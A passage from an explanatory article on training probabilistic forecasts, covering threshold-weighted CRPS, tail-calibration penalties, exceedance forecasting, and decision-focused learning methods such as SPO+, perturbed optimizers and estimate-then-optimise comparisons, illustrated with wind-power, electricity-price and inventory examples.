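A modeller can avoid much of the overall loss by keeping the ordinary CRPS in the training loss:

loss = CRPS + γ × twCRPS.

The mixed loss is itself a threshold-weighted CRPS, with a weight of 1 below the threshold and 1 + γ above it. It is strictly proper because every threshold has some weight. With γ = 20 and the threshold at the 90th percentile, the normal model kept nearly all of its gain in the tail, and its overall CRPS was 1.6% worse instead of 3.6%. At some groups of stations, the mixed loss even gave a better twCRPS than training on the twCRPS alone. The mixed loss is also safer when few observations exceed the threshold, because training on the twCRPS alone can then produce a very poor model.

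Alternatively, the modeller can train one model on each score and blend their distributions:

F = λ × F_CRPS + (1 − λ) × F_twCRPS.

With λ = 0.6, the blend kept most of the gain in the tail and avoided most of the overall loss. The modeller can change λ later without retraining, but changing γ means training a new model. But blending two distributions makes the result wider, which can worsen the calibration of forecasts that already have the right spread. The researchers also tried making λ depend on how close the ensemble mean was to the threshold, which did not improve substantially on a fixed value.

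The two methods can give very similar results. Either is a better starting point than the twCRPS alone if anyone uses the forecasts below the threshold.

### Penalising poor tail calibration

A model can improve its twCRPS by becoming sharper and still be badly calibrated in the tail. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues therefore add a direct penalty:

loss = average score + γ × TMCB,

where TMCB is a measure of tail miscalibration. It combines the occurrence ratio O (observed exceedances divided by predicted ones) with the severity values z, both described earlier. With the z values of the n outcomes above the threshold sorted from lowest to highest,

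TMCB = average of |O × zᵢ − i/n|.

Suppose five storms occur, with z values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the forecasts predicted five storms, O is 1 and the penalty is zero. If they predicted only four, O is 1.25, the five gaps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and the penalty is 0.15.

The penalty is not a proper score, and it is not defined for a single day. But with enough data it is zero for the true distribution, so a model that can represent that distribution still minimises its expected loss by forecasting it. Both parts are necessary, because when the researchers penalised only the severity part, the z values became more even but the forecasts got much worse on every other measure.

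They tested the penalty on 72-hour wind forecasts for the same 124 stations, with a threshold of 12.5 m/s, which about 2.5% of observations exceed. There were three kinds of model:

- a simple regression like the one in the earlier study;
- a neural network that sets the centre and width of the same truncated normal distribution;
- a generative network that turns random numbers into sample wind speeds, with no fixed shape of distribution.

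None of them was reliably calibrated in the tail after training on the CRPS alone, so a more flexible model did not solve the problem. The researchers trained each network 100 times from different random starting points. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely, so checking only these usual measures would not have shown which versions were well calibrated in the tail.

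The table compares the penalty with the mixed loss, using γ = 5 for both. The figures are the changes that Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues report on the test data, relative to training on the CRPS alone. Negative numbers are improvements. The results for the networks are averages over the 100 versions.

| Model | Added term | CRPS | twCRPS | Overall miscalibration | Tail miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
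| Regression | Tail penalty | +4.8% | +1.2% | +187% | −65% |
| Regression | twCRPS | +0.1% | −0.1% | +14% | −45% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +0.1% | +0.7% | +16% | −2% |
| Neural network | twCRPS | +0.1% | −0.3% | −10% | −49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | +1.0% | +2.0% | +42% | −57% |
| Generative network | twCRPS | +0.2% | −0.4% | −1% | −49% |

The 187% increase is smaller in absolute terms than the 65% improvement in the tail, because the regression was well calibrated overall to begin with. The two terms are on different scales, so the same value of γ does not mean the same emphasis for both.

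Even so, the mixed loss looks like the better choice in this experiment. It roughly halved the tail miscalibration of all three models and barely changed their CRPS. The penalty reduced this miscalibration more for two of the models, but it worsened CRPS and twCRPS for all three. It helped most when a network's tail was badly calibrated, and it could do slight harm when the tail was already well calibrated.

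A penalty for overall miscalibration is no substitute. It made the neural network 41% better calibrated overall but 59% worse calibrated in the tail.

### Forecasting only whether the threshold is crossed

The harbour master needs a single probability, so a modeller could put all the weight on one threshold and train a model to forecast only whether the wind will exceed it. *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) compares this approach with forecasting the full distribution and calculating the probability from it.

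They used observations and weather model output for south-eastern France from 2016 to 2018, covering 278 stations for wind and 268 for hourly rain. Both approaches had the same inputs and the same neural network, apart from the final layer and the loss. The direct models minimised the log score of the yes-or-no event and needed a separate network for each threshold. The full-distribution models minimised the log score of the actual wind speed or rainfall, so one network served every threshold. These are the log scores for the event itself, with lower scores better:

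| Event | Frequency | Direct, 1 hour ahead | Full, 1 hour ahead | Direct, 6 hours ahead | Full, 6 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 5% | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 0.111 |
| Wind | 0.5% | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Rain | about 4% | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.104 | 0.093 |
| Rain | about 0.4% | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

The full distribution did better in every case, with a larger relative advantage for rarer events. For the heaviest rain six hours ahead, the direct model had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of the long-run frequency.

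The direct approach discards information. A wind just below the threshold and a flat calm both count as "no", although the near miss says much more about the conditions that lead to strong winds. The shop's demand, which follows an exponential distribution, shows how much this can matter. One modeller estimates the chance p of exceeding some level by counting how often it happens in N days. Another estimates the mean demand and calculates the chance from the exponential formula. The variances of their estimates are approximately

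counting: p(1 − p)/N

fitting: p²(ln p)²/N.

To be equally accurate, the modeller who counts needs about three times as many days of data as the one who fits the full distribution for a 2% event, and about 21 times as many for a 0.1% event. Baggio and Muzy derive a similar result for normally distributed outcomes with a predictable mean. As the event's probability p falls, the ratio of the full-distribution approach's squared error to the direct approach's shrinks in proportion to p ln(1/p).

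Both calculations assume that the full distribution has the right shape. If the second modeller fits a normal distribution to the same demand, the forecast chance of exceeding the true 98% quantile is 0.2% instead of 2%, however many days the data cover. Simple counting then has a smaller typical error once there are about 60 days of data.

In the French data, three distributions for rainfall gave similar scores, though one was slightly worse. Baggio and Muzy warn that a distribution with an unsuitable shape could remove the advantage altogether. Their scores include the validation data they used to decide when to stop training, so the exact values may be too favourable, but the models ranked the same way on the test data alone.

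They did not test a weighted loss, but the result suggests why keeping the ordinary CRPS alongside a weighted score can help. Ordinary days contain information about extreme ones, and a model trained with a loss that ignores the ordinary days has to learn the tail from a few cases.

### Learning the weights from past results

A company may know what its past forecasts earned or cost without knowing which thresholds mattered. Shahroudi and colleagues use such records to learn the weights. Their method starts from a proper score L and changes it in two ways:

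S(P, y) = h(L(ν(P), ν(y))).

The function ν stretches or compresses the outcome scale of both the forecast and the observation, and h adjusts the final score. When L is the CRPS, stretching a range of outcomes gives the thresholds in that range more weight. A small neural network learns both functions by fitting S to the recorded costs or profits.

Shahroudi and colleagues prove that if L is strictly proper, then S is also strictly proper exactly when ν is one-to-one and h is a straight line with a positive slope. A curved h changes which forecast has the best average score. For example, squaring the Brier score doesn't change the order of scores on any single day, but a forecaster who believes the chance of a gale is 20% would then get the best expected score by reporting 39%. The condition on ν is needed only for strict propriety, as the twCRPS above a danger level illustrates.

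If two threshold-weighted scores have positive weights with the same total, a suitable stretching of the scale turns one into the other. In a test with artificial costs generated from known weights, the network recovered those weights almost exactly.

No such transformation turns the log score into the CRPS. Shahroudi and colleagues illustrate this with the uniform forecast described earlier. Stretching the scale could make that forecast's constant log score vary, but the log score would still depend only on the forecast density at the outcome. Suppose the wind turns out to be 17 m/s. One forecast spreads its probability evenly from 16.5 to 17.5 m/s. Another has the same density between 16.9 and 17.1 m/s but puts the remaining 80% of its probability near 40 m/s. The two forecasts have equal log scores, before and after any stretching, but the second has a far worse CRPS.

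Threshold weights cannot match every user's costs either. The twCRPS changes how the imagined users are distributed over thresholds, but at each threshold their cost-loss ratios are still evenly spread from 0 to 1. It can therefore emphasise winds above 20 m/s, but not the harbour master's cost-loss ratio of 0.15.

The method was still useful in a more realistic test, in which a seafood distributor decides each month how much tuna to buy. Shahroudi and colleagues measured how closely ranking cases by score agreed with ranking them by profit, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Replacing the ordinary CRPS with the learned score raised the agreement from −0.22 to 0.70 on one set of test data and from 0.51 to 0.79 on another.

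These figures measure agreement across individual forecasts, so they do not establish that the learned score would pick the most profitable model. The researchers leave training a forecaster on the score to future work. The learned weights also stay the same every month, although the cost of ordering too little changes with the price of tuna. A loss based on the decision cost itself can account for those changes.

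## How can a forecaster be trained on the cost of decisions?

The outcomes that matter to a user can change from day to day, while threshold weights stay fixed. In a light breeze, a wind farm's offer depends on whether the wind will reach 8 or 10 m/s, and in a storm it depends on whether the turbines will shut down. A modeller can handle both cases with decision-focused learning, which means training on the decision loss, the cost of acting on the forecast. The training program has to calculate how a small change in the forecast would change the action, but for many decisions a small change would have no effect.

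### One training step

Suppose a wind farm promises to deliver a fraction a of its capacity and then produces a fraction p. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, use the cost

c(a, p) = −a + λ max(a − p, 0)².

The first term is the revenue from the promise, and the second is a penalty for any shortfall, with λ setting its severity. With λ = 5, one training step might go like this:

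1. The model produces five samples of tomorrow's output: 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.
2. A solver finds the promise a* with the lowest average cost over these samples. This is the Bayes act, here 0.45.
3. The farm actually produces 0.25, so the promise costs −0.45 + 5 × 0.2² = −0.25. At this point, promising slightly more would raise the cost by 1 per unit promised.
4. The training program calculates how each of the model's parameters affected the cost, and adjusts the parameters to lower it.

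The last step uses the chain rule. For a parameter θ and samples x₁, …, x_M,

∂c/∂θ = ∂c/∂a × Σₘ (∂a*/∂xₘ × ∂xₘ/∂θ).

The first factor is the 1 from step 3, and standard software calculates ∂xₘ/∂θ. The effect of a sample on the promise, ∂a*/∂xₘ, is harder to find because the solver returns a number rather than a formula.

Implicit differentiation finds it from the condition that defines the best promise. At a*, the average slope of the cost over the samples is zero. If one sample moves slightly, a* must move just enough to make the average slope zero again. Therefore

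∂a*/∂xₘ = − [∂²c/∂a∂x at (a*, xₘ)] / [Σⱼ ∂²c/∂a² at (a*, xⱼ)].

In the example, the numerator is −10 for the two samples below 0.45 and zero for the other three, and the denominator is 20. Raising either of the two lowest samples by 0.01 therefore raises the promise by 0.005, while small changes in the other three have no effect. Since the farm promised too much, the training step lowers the two lowest samples. If each falls by 0.05, the promise falls to 0.40 and the day's cost falls from −0.25 to about −0.29. On a day when the farm produces more than it promised, the step raises the same two samples.

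If the model forecasts wind speed instead of power, each sample's effect also depends on the slope of the power curve. Where the curve is flat, a small change in the forecast wind speed changes neither the forecast power nor the promise.

### Why does the gradient vanish?

The formula applies only when the best action lies strictly between its limits. Suppose the five samples are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 1. The average cost is still falling at a = 1, so the farm promises its full capacity, and small changes in the samples don't change that promise. If a storm then shuts the turbines down, the cost is −1 + 5 = 4, the worst possible result in this problem. But the gradient is zero, so training on this outcome doesn't change the model.

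The problem is worse for linear programmes, which optimise a linear objective under linear constraints. Their solutions lie at corners of the set of allowed actions, and a small change in the forecast usually leaves the solution at the same corner. For example, a driver might choose between two routes with forecast times of 10 and 12 minutes. The driver takes the first, but the actual times are 15 and 12 minutes, so the loss is 3 minutes. Changing the first forecast to 10.1 minutes makes no difference. The loss stays at 3 until that forecast passes 12 minutes, then drops to zero. Its gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The same problem arises when the harbour master chooses between opening and closing the port.

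*You Shall Pass* (2023) proves a more general result for convex problems. Each constraint that binds at the solution blocks the action from moving in one direction. The training gradient is zero whenever the true cost changes only along combinations of these blocked directions, even if the action is far from the best one. This happens more often when more constraints bind, and at a typical corner of a linear programme the binding constraints block every direction.

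### The first solutions

In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) showed how to train a probabilistic model through a constrained decision problem. The formula above comes from differentiating the condition for an unconstrained optimum. They did the same with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations that hold at a constrained optimum.

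In the main test by Donti and colleagues, a grid operator schedules electricity generation for the next 24 hours. A shortage costs 100 times as much as a surplus of the same size, apart from a smaller quadratic term, and output can change only by a limited amount from one hour to the next. A neural network forecasts each hour's demand as a normal distribution. They first trained the network on squared error, then adjusted it to lower the operator's cost. They used seven years of data for training and 1.75 years for testing. The adjusted network had a 38.6% lower cost than the original but a larger squared error.

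A third network achieved most of this gain with a simpler method. It still minimised squared error, but gave more weight to training cases that had led to high costs. The decision-focused network's cost was only 8.6% lower, although the simpler method's results varied widely between runs. Another network, which skipped the forecast and chose the schedule directly from the inputs, could not learn to keep within the limit on hourly changes. Donti and colleagues also tested electricity trading with a battery. Decision-focused training gave better average results, but the differences were not statistically significant.

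The same year, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed a method that also works for linear programmes. It replaces the decision loss with a surrogate, a similar loss with a useful gradient. Let y be the list of actual costs, such as the travel time on each route, and let ŷ be the forecast. Write a(ŷ) for the cheapest action under the forecast and y·a for the total cost of action a. The hindsight cost of using the forecast is

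SPO = y·a(ŷ) − y·a(y),

where SPO stands for "smart predict-then-optimise". The surrogate is

SPO+ = maxₐ [(y − 2ŷ)·a] + 2ŷ·a(y) − y·a(y).

For the driver, y = (15, 12) and ŷ = (10, 12), so y − 2ŷ = (−5, −12) and the maximum is −5. SPO+ is therefore −5 + 24 − 12 = 7, compared with a true hindsight cost of 3. SPO+ is never below the hindsight cost. It is also convex, so it has no separate valleys in which training on the forecast could get stuck. Where its slope exists, the slope is

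2 × [a(y) − a(2ŷ − y)].

The comparison forecast 2ŷ − y is (5, 12), which makes the first route look faster, but the second was the best choice in hindsight. The slope of the loss is therefore −2 for the first route's forecast and +2 for the second's, so a training step raises the first forecast and lowers the second. SPO+ is zero once the first forecast exceeds the second by at least 1.5 minutes, half the true difference. In a two-way choice like this one, SPO+ is equivalent to the hinge loss used to train support vector machines, an older type of classifier.

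Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that the forecast with the lowest expected SPO+ also leads to the lowest expected cost if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, then bounded the excess decision cost in terms of the excess SPO+.

Symmetry matters because real delays are often skewed. Suppose the first route is 1 minute quicker on four days in five but 10 minutes slower on the fifth. That route is 1.2 minutes slower on average, so the driver should avoid it. A forecast of this correct average difference has an expected SPO+ of 4.24. A forecast that the first route will be half a minute quicker has an expected SPO+ of only 2.2, the lowest possible, but leads the driver to choose the route that is slower on average. The decision loss is proper because a correct forecast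 minimizes its expected value, and SPO+ can lose this property when delays are skewed.

### Adding noise, or avoiding the solver

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, add random noise to the forecast, solve the problem many times and average the solutions. The average action changes gradually with the forecast, so the loss has a slope that a training program can follow. Suppose the noise in the difference between the driver's two forecasts is normal with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. With forecasts of 10 and 12 minutes, the driver takes the first route in 84% of the noisy versions, for an average hindsight cost of 2.52 minutes. If the first forecast rises to 11 minutes, the share falls to 69% and the average cost to 2.07 minutes.

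The method works with any existing solver. However, more noise makes the training problem less like the real one, and each training step requires solving the problem several times. Berthet and colleagues connect the method to the Fenchel–Young losses, a family of convex surrogates. For a problem that minimises cost, the gradient of such a loss is the best action in hindsight minus the average noisy action, so training does not require differentiating through the solver.

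The modeller can also add a small quadratic term to a linear programme so that its solution moves smoothly with the forecast, which makes it possible to train on the decision loss itself. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) reports that a surrogate loss is still worthwhile after this smoothing. Combining the two gave decision costs similar to or lower than those of other surrogate-based methods, and a fast approximate solver greatly reduced training time.

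Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, remove the solver from training altogether. Their method relies on two features of problems with linear costs. Multiplying every forecast cost by the same number does not change the decision, so only the proportions between the forecast costs matter. Multiplying every actual cost by ten makes a mistake ten times as expensive. Their loss is

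WISE(ŷ, y) = ‖y‖ × ‖ŷ − y/‖y‖‖²,

where ‖y‖ is the length of the cost vector. The model learns the direction of the vector, and days with large costs count more. For example, travel times of 30 and 40 minutes have the same direction as 3 and 4 minutes, namely (0.6, 0.8). But the first day gets ten times the weight, because choosing the wrong route wastes 10 minutes instead of 1.

The forecast with the lowest expected loss is the average cost vector divided by the average length. This forecast is proportional to the true average, so it leads to the best decision without assuming symmetry, and the driver in the skewed example would go the right way. But the formula doesn't account for which actions are possible, so it gives a model that cannot forecast every road well no signal about which roads matter for a particular journey.

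Wan and Liu tested the method with linear models on artificial data. On a grid with 40 road segments, it trained 4 to 100 times faster than decision-focused methods that call a solver. Its routes were better than theirs when the linear model was correct, and similar when the model was badly wrong. In a packing problem with 16 items, it clearly did better than the other methods when training sets were small.

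These solver-free and surrogate methods forecast one number for each cost. That is enough when the total cost is linear in the unknown quantities, because the best action then depends only on their averages. The wind farm's shortfall penalty is not linear, so the farm needs a predictive distribution.

### Why keep a general score in the loss?

The decision loss is proper, as explained earlier, but usually not strictly proper. In the wind farm example, the three highest samples could lie anywhere above 0.45, and the two lowest could both be 0.2. The promise would still be 0.45, so the decision loss would be the same. Training on this loss alone therefore doesn't determine exactly where these samples lie.

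Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the problem with two roads whose travel times depend on one predictor. They fitted a straight line to each road's times, using 20 observations. Minimizing squared error gave lines that were close to the data but often predicted the wrong road to be faster, while minimizing the SPO loss gave lines that identified the faster road in all 20 cases but were nowhere near the data. Any pair of lines that crossed in the right place would have done equally well. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggested mixing the SPO loss with squared error, and Donti and colleagues recommended a weighted combination of decision cost and log score.

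Raeth and Ludwig apply this idea to models that produce samples. Their loss is

(1 − w) × energy score + w × decision loss,

where w is at least 0 and less than 1. For a single quantity such as wind speed, the energy score is the CRPS. The combined loss is strictly proper. If the true distribution is Q, a forecast P has an expected excess loss of

(1 − w) × (excess energy score of P) + w × (regret of P).

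The first term is positive for every P other than Q, and the second is never negative, so only the true distribution reaches the minimum. In practice, w affects which errors an imperfect model makes.

This proof assumes that the solver uses the full predictive distribution, but in training it uses only a few samples, so the action contains some random error. Raeth and Ludwig prove that the resulting distortion shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of samples, but their bound grows without limit as w approaches 1. In their artificial example, using ten samples raised the expected cost by about 1% to 2%.

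Before training, they scale the two losses to a similar size so that w means roughly the same thing for different cost functions. They suggest trying a few values of w, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and choosing the one that improves decisions most without worsening the energy score by more than the user can accept.

### Three tests of the combined loss

Raeth and Ludwig used two kinds of small neural network. One produces its samples in a single step, and the other, like GenCast, is a diffusion model.

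The first test uses an artificial hazard. Outcomes cluster around 0 and 2.5, and the higher cluster is dangerous. Its probability varies with the input and averages 40%. The user chooses a level of protection between 0 and 1. A diffusion model trained only on the energy score gave the dangerous cluster too little probability and often led to the wrong level of protection. Increasing w, the weight on the decision loss, corrected much of this error. At w = 1, without the energy score, the model still led to suitable levels of protection, but its samples spread far outside both clusters. With 12,800 training cases, eight times the usual number, adding the decision loss no longer lowered the cost of decisions.

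**Wind power.** The second test used the promise and penalty described above for a site in the Norwegian North Sea. The models forecast wind speed six hours ahead, using ERA5 data from 2005 to 2019 for training and 2021 for testing. The modelled turbines reach full output at 15 m/s and shut down above about 22 m/s, so they are shut down about 5% of the time. For the diffusion model with λ = 5, Raeth and Ludwig compared w = 0.9 with training on the energy score alone. With w = 0.9, the energy score improved by 12%, the decision loss by 11% and decision calibration by 22% when the observed wind was above 20 m/s. Results were slightly worse at wind speeds that give full output, and hardly changed at lower speeds. The overall decision loss was nearly the same.

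The power curve explains this pattern. It drops steeply near the shutdown speed, so a small change in a wind sample there can change the promise a lot. Where output is constant, the decision loss gives no gradient, and the energy score has only a tenth of its usual scale relative to the decision loss.

The figures for strong winds should be read with caution, because scoring only cases with extreme outcomes rewards forecasts that exaggerate the danger. This effect probably does not explain the whole gain, since the diffusion model's energy score over all cases also improved. But the single-step model with λ = 10 did exaggerate wind speeds near the shutdown threshold. The sample also had only 105 cases above 20 m/s, and some probably came from the same storms.

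The single-step model was already well calibrated in strong winds, so the decision loss improved it consistently there only at that highest penalty. Raeth and Ludwig also retrained the model on the ordinary version of the energy score, which makes small ensembles too narrow. Its forecasts of strong winds were then worse to begin with, and the decision loss improved them at every penalty. Using the fair version of the score instead gave much of the same improvement and also helped at ordinary wind speeds. A modeller should therefore correct general faults, such as ensembles that are too narrow, before turning to the decision loss.

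**Frost.** In the third test, models forecast winter temperatures in Berlin 24 hours ahead for a user deciding how much frost protection to apply. Frost occurred in about a quarter of cases, so the models could already learn plenty about it from the energy score. Adding the decision loss barely changed costs, and the energy score worsened as w increased. Decision calibration improved by about 15% for the single-step model when missed frosts cost twice as much as unnecessary protection.

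That improvement may be less useful than it looks, because Raeth and Ludwig measured decision calibration by the case-by-case cost gap, which can favour overconfident forecasts. For w above 0.5, some forecasts did become far too narrow around freezing point. The diffusion model's forecasts were already too cold on frosty days, and adding the decision loss did not correct them. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that its samples may have been so far below freezing that small changes no longer affected the protection decision.

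### What if the forecast changes after training?

Decision-focused training assumes that users act on the same forecast that the loss evaluated, but users often adjust forecasts first. Mukherjee and Panda (2026) study one such adjustment in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*. India's day-ahead electricity market has a price cap, so a battery operator might lower every forecast above the cap to the cap. This clipping looks harmless because it moves every forecast it changes closer to the actual price.

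Suppose a battery can buy one unit of electricity in the first period and sell it in the second. The actual prices are 5 and 10, the cap is 10, and trading costs 4 in total. The forecast prices are 7 and 14.

| | Forecast prices | Forecast price difference | Decision | Actual profit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | 7 and 14 | 7 | Trade | 1 | 10 |
| After clipping | 7 and 10 | 3 | Do not trade | 0 | 2 |

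The original forecast has an SPO+ loss of zero because it favors the best decision by a large enough margin. Clipping the forecast reduces its error but loses all the profit.

This can happen because SPO+ barely constrains the general level of forecast prices. Adding the same amount to every forecast price does not change the trades of a battery that loses no energy. A forecast for such a battery could therefore have zero SPO+ loss even if all its prices were above the cap. Clipping would lower every price to the cap, and the battery would never trade because the prices would be identical.

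Real batteries lose energy, so the overall level of forecast prices has a small effect on their trades. For a battery that loses 15%, adding 100 rupees to every price has the same effect as adding 15 rupees to the cost of each unit it buys. In the Indian data, adding 573 rupees per megawatt-hour (MWh) to every price in an ordinary regression forecast gave the lowest SPO+ loss, but this reduced the average loss by only about 19 rupees a day, out of about 5,500. A higher level reduced the SPO+ loss because the comparison forecast in SPO+, 2ŷ − y, doubles the forecast's errors. The doubled errors create false price differences that make too many trades look profitable, and raising every price removes some of these trades.

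Mukherjee and Panda then trained models to forecast prices for each quarter-hour, using the market's data from April 2022. Their battery can deliver 1 MW for four hours. In the first year of forecasts, a linear model trained on the sum of SPO+ and squared error forecast prices that were too high by an average of 2,449 rupees per MWh, in a market where prices were capped at 10,000 to 12,000. Most of this error came from stopping the training too early. Increasing the number of training steps at each update from 150 to 5,000 reduced it to 427 rupees.

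The table shows how much less profit the battery made that year than it would have made if the prices had been known in advance. The figures are in lakh (hundreds of thousands) of rupees per MW of capacity.

| Forecast | Lost profit |
|---|---|
| SPO+ model with 150 steps, clipped | 6.52 |
| Same forecast, not clipped | 5.64 |
| Same forecast with its daily average taken from the ordinary regression, clipped or not | 4.93 |
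| Ordinary regression | 4.45 |

Clipping did almost no harm on days when it affected up to a quarter of the prices, but it cost 4.4% of the profit available with perfect foresight on days when it affected between a quarter and a half. The battery sells in only about 16 to 23 of the day's 96 periods, so clipping changed its choices mainly when it made more periods than that look equally expensive.

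Training on the clipped forecast did not solve the problem. Small changes in a forecast price above the cap no longer affect the loss, so the gradient for that price is zero, as it was for the wind farm's promised output at full capacity. A better solution is anchoring, which takes the daily average price from a separate model and uses decision-focused training only for the pattern within the day. Operators can also keep the schedule from the unclipped forecast, since the cap applies only to actual prices.

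Even after anchoring, the decision-focused models did not outperform the best statistical forecasts. Mukherjee and Panda tested them on 1,158 days from July 2023 to August 2026, and then on 53 later days when 62% of prices were at the cap. These are some of the results, again as lost profit in lakh rupees per MW per year:

| Forecaster | Main test | Later days |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three statistical forecasts | 2.43 | 2.90 |
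| LASSO, a regression that selects its inputs | 2.71 | 2.90 |
| Neural network with SPO+, anchored | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| Linear model with SPO+, not anchored | 3.09 | 3.13 |
| Linear model with SPO+, anchored | 3.10 | 3.12 |
| Ordinary regression | 3.17 | 2.67 |
| Linear model with a Fenchel–Young loss, anchored | 3.50 | 4.65 |

In the main test, using the average of the three statistical forecasts (the ordinary regression, the LASSO and a tree-based model) earned 0.47 lakh a year more than using the best decision-focused model. The difference was statistically clear, but it was only about 0.7% of the profit with perfect foresight. It held for eight battery designs, and training the decision-focused models for longer did not eliminate it.

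The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the LASSO used more information about past prices than the SPO+ models did. Mukherjee and Panda had also found that the LASSO and the three-forecast average performed well in earlier work on the same data. It is fairer to compare the linear SPO+ models with the ordinary regression, which had the same inputs. Their profits in the main test did not differ significantly from the regression's. On the 53 later days, both lost significantly more profit than the regression, although estimates from so short a period are imprecise.

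## When does training on the decision beat fitting the distribution first?

Decision-focused training cut a grid operator's costs by more than a third in one of the tests above, but for a battery in India it earned no more than ordinary regression did. Statistical theory gives one reason for these mixed results. If the model cannot represent the true distribution, training on the decision produces decisions that are at least as good in the long run, and often better. If it can, fitting the distribution first is usually better because it uses the data more fully.

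### The same model trained in two ways

Let p_θ be a model's predictive distribution when its parameters are θ, and let a_θ be the Bayes act under that distribution. Given past outcomes y₁, …, yₙ, estimate-then-optimise picks the θ with the lowest average log score,

(1/n) Σᵢ −log p_θ(yᵢ).

Decision-focused training picks the θ with the lowest average decision loss,

(1/n) Σᵢ c(a_θ, yᵢ).

Either way, the user then takes the action a_θ. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares both methods with sample average approximation, which uses no model and takes the action that would have had the lowest average cost in the past.

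With the costs used in their simulations, a merchant loses €1 on each tonne left unsold and €5 on each tonne of unmet demand, so the best order is the 5/6 quantile of demand, about the 83rd percentile. If demand is normal with a mean of 3 tonnes and a standard deviation of 1 tonne, the best order is 3.97 tonnes, at an expected cost of €1.50.

Suppose the merchant knows the standard deviation and must estimate only the mean. Estimate-then-optimise takes the average of past demands and orders 0.97 tonnes more than that. Decision-focused training picks the mean that would have made past orders cheapest, which puts the order at the 83% quantile of past demands. Sample average approximation gives the same order in this case.

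With n observations, the variance of the order is 1/n under estimate-then-optimise and about 2.2/n under decision-focused training, so decision-focused training needs more than twice as much data to be equally accurate. It uses only whether each demand was above or below the order because, as with the wind farm's offer, that alone determines the effect of a slightly larger order. Estimate-then-optimise averages the demands, so it also uses how far each one was from the order. With 50 observations, the expected cost is 1.0% above the minimum for estimate-then-optimise and 2.2% for decision-focused training.

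### When the model is right

Elmachtoub and colleagues proved a general version of this result for smooth decision problems and large samples. The expected cost is lowest at the true parameters θ₀, so small errors in the estimate θ̂ raise it only quadratically:

regret ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ₀),

where the matrix H describes how sharply the cost rises in each direction. With many observations, the error θ̂ − θ₀ is approximately normal with covariance matrix V/n. The regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/n under both methods, and only V differs. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical result in statistics, maximum likelihood has the smallest V that a well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. A smaller V makes a regret above any given level less likely.

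This ordering, called first-order stochastic dominance, is a stronger result than lower average regret. A merchant who cares only about avoiding rare large losses should also prefer estimate-then-optimise. With 50 observations, estimate-then-optimise has about an 8% chance of producing an order whose expected cost is more than 3% above the minimum, compared with about 25% for decision-focused training.

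When the model is right, sample average approximation does no better than decision-focused training, and it can do worse because it ignores the model's information about how different decisions are related. The ranking of the two model-based methods also holds under constraints, such as limited storage, and for forecasts that depend on inputs, such as the weather.

The proof assumes that different parameters near the true ones lead to different decisions. Its simplest version requires the model to have no more parameters than the user has quantities to choose. It would not cover a merchant who had to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation, because many combinations of the two give the same order. Estimate-then-optimise would still do better there, since the variance of its order would be about 1.5/n.

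The theorem also doesn't cover large neural networks, because many settings of their parameters give the same forecast. In Raeth and Ludwig's test with an artificial hazard, the decision loss stopped helping once the network had more training data. The network's earlier errors therefore probably came from limited data rather than an inability to represent the truth.

### Problems with linear costs

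In smooth problems, regret shrinks at the same rate whether we train on the decision or fit the distribution first. The rates can differ when the objective is linear, as in choosing between two routes. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) showed in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that regret can shrink much faster when we fit first, if the model is right.

A forecast made without regard to the decision can do so well because the wrong choices it leads to tend to matter little. Suppose the difference between two routes' average times varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything up to 10 minutes either way. If the forecast of this difference has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 minute, the driver takes the wrong route mostly on days when the two are almost equal, and the average regret is only 1.5 seconds.

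Halving the forecast error halves both the share of days with a wrong choice and the time lost on those days, so regret falls to a quarter. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, so regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, although the forecast error shrinks only as 1/√n. This depends on near ties being uncommon. If the routes were almost equal every day, halving the error would reduce regret by less.

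### When the model is wrong

If the merchant assumes the wrong standard deviation, estimate-then-optimise still finds the right mean but adds the wrong margin to it. Decision-focused training compensates by shifting the mean. With an assumed standard deviation of 2 tonnes, it gives a mean of 2.03 tonnes instead of 3, which is a worse forecast but leads to the right order.

| Assumed standard deviation | Lasting extra cost of estimate-then-optimise | Observations before decision-focused training is cheaper |
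|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0% | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.5% | About 150 |
| 1.2 | 1.8% | About 40 |
| 2 | 33% | Only a few |

A model with a small fault can therefore still favour estimate-then-optimise when data are scarce.

In general, as data accumulate, estimate-then-optimise approaches the parameters with the best expected log score, and decision-focused training approaches those with the lowest expected cost. Decision-focused training therefore can't have higher lasting regret than estimate-then-optimise with the same model. The two would have equal lasting regret if, for example, the merchant's cost were the squared difference between order and demand, because only the mean would matter and the wrong standard deviation would do no harm. Sample average approximation has no lasting regret in problems without inputs, because no model restricts its choice. This ranking of the three methods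 is the reverse of the one for a correct model.

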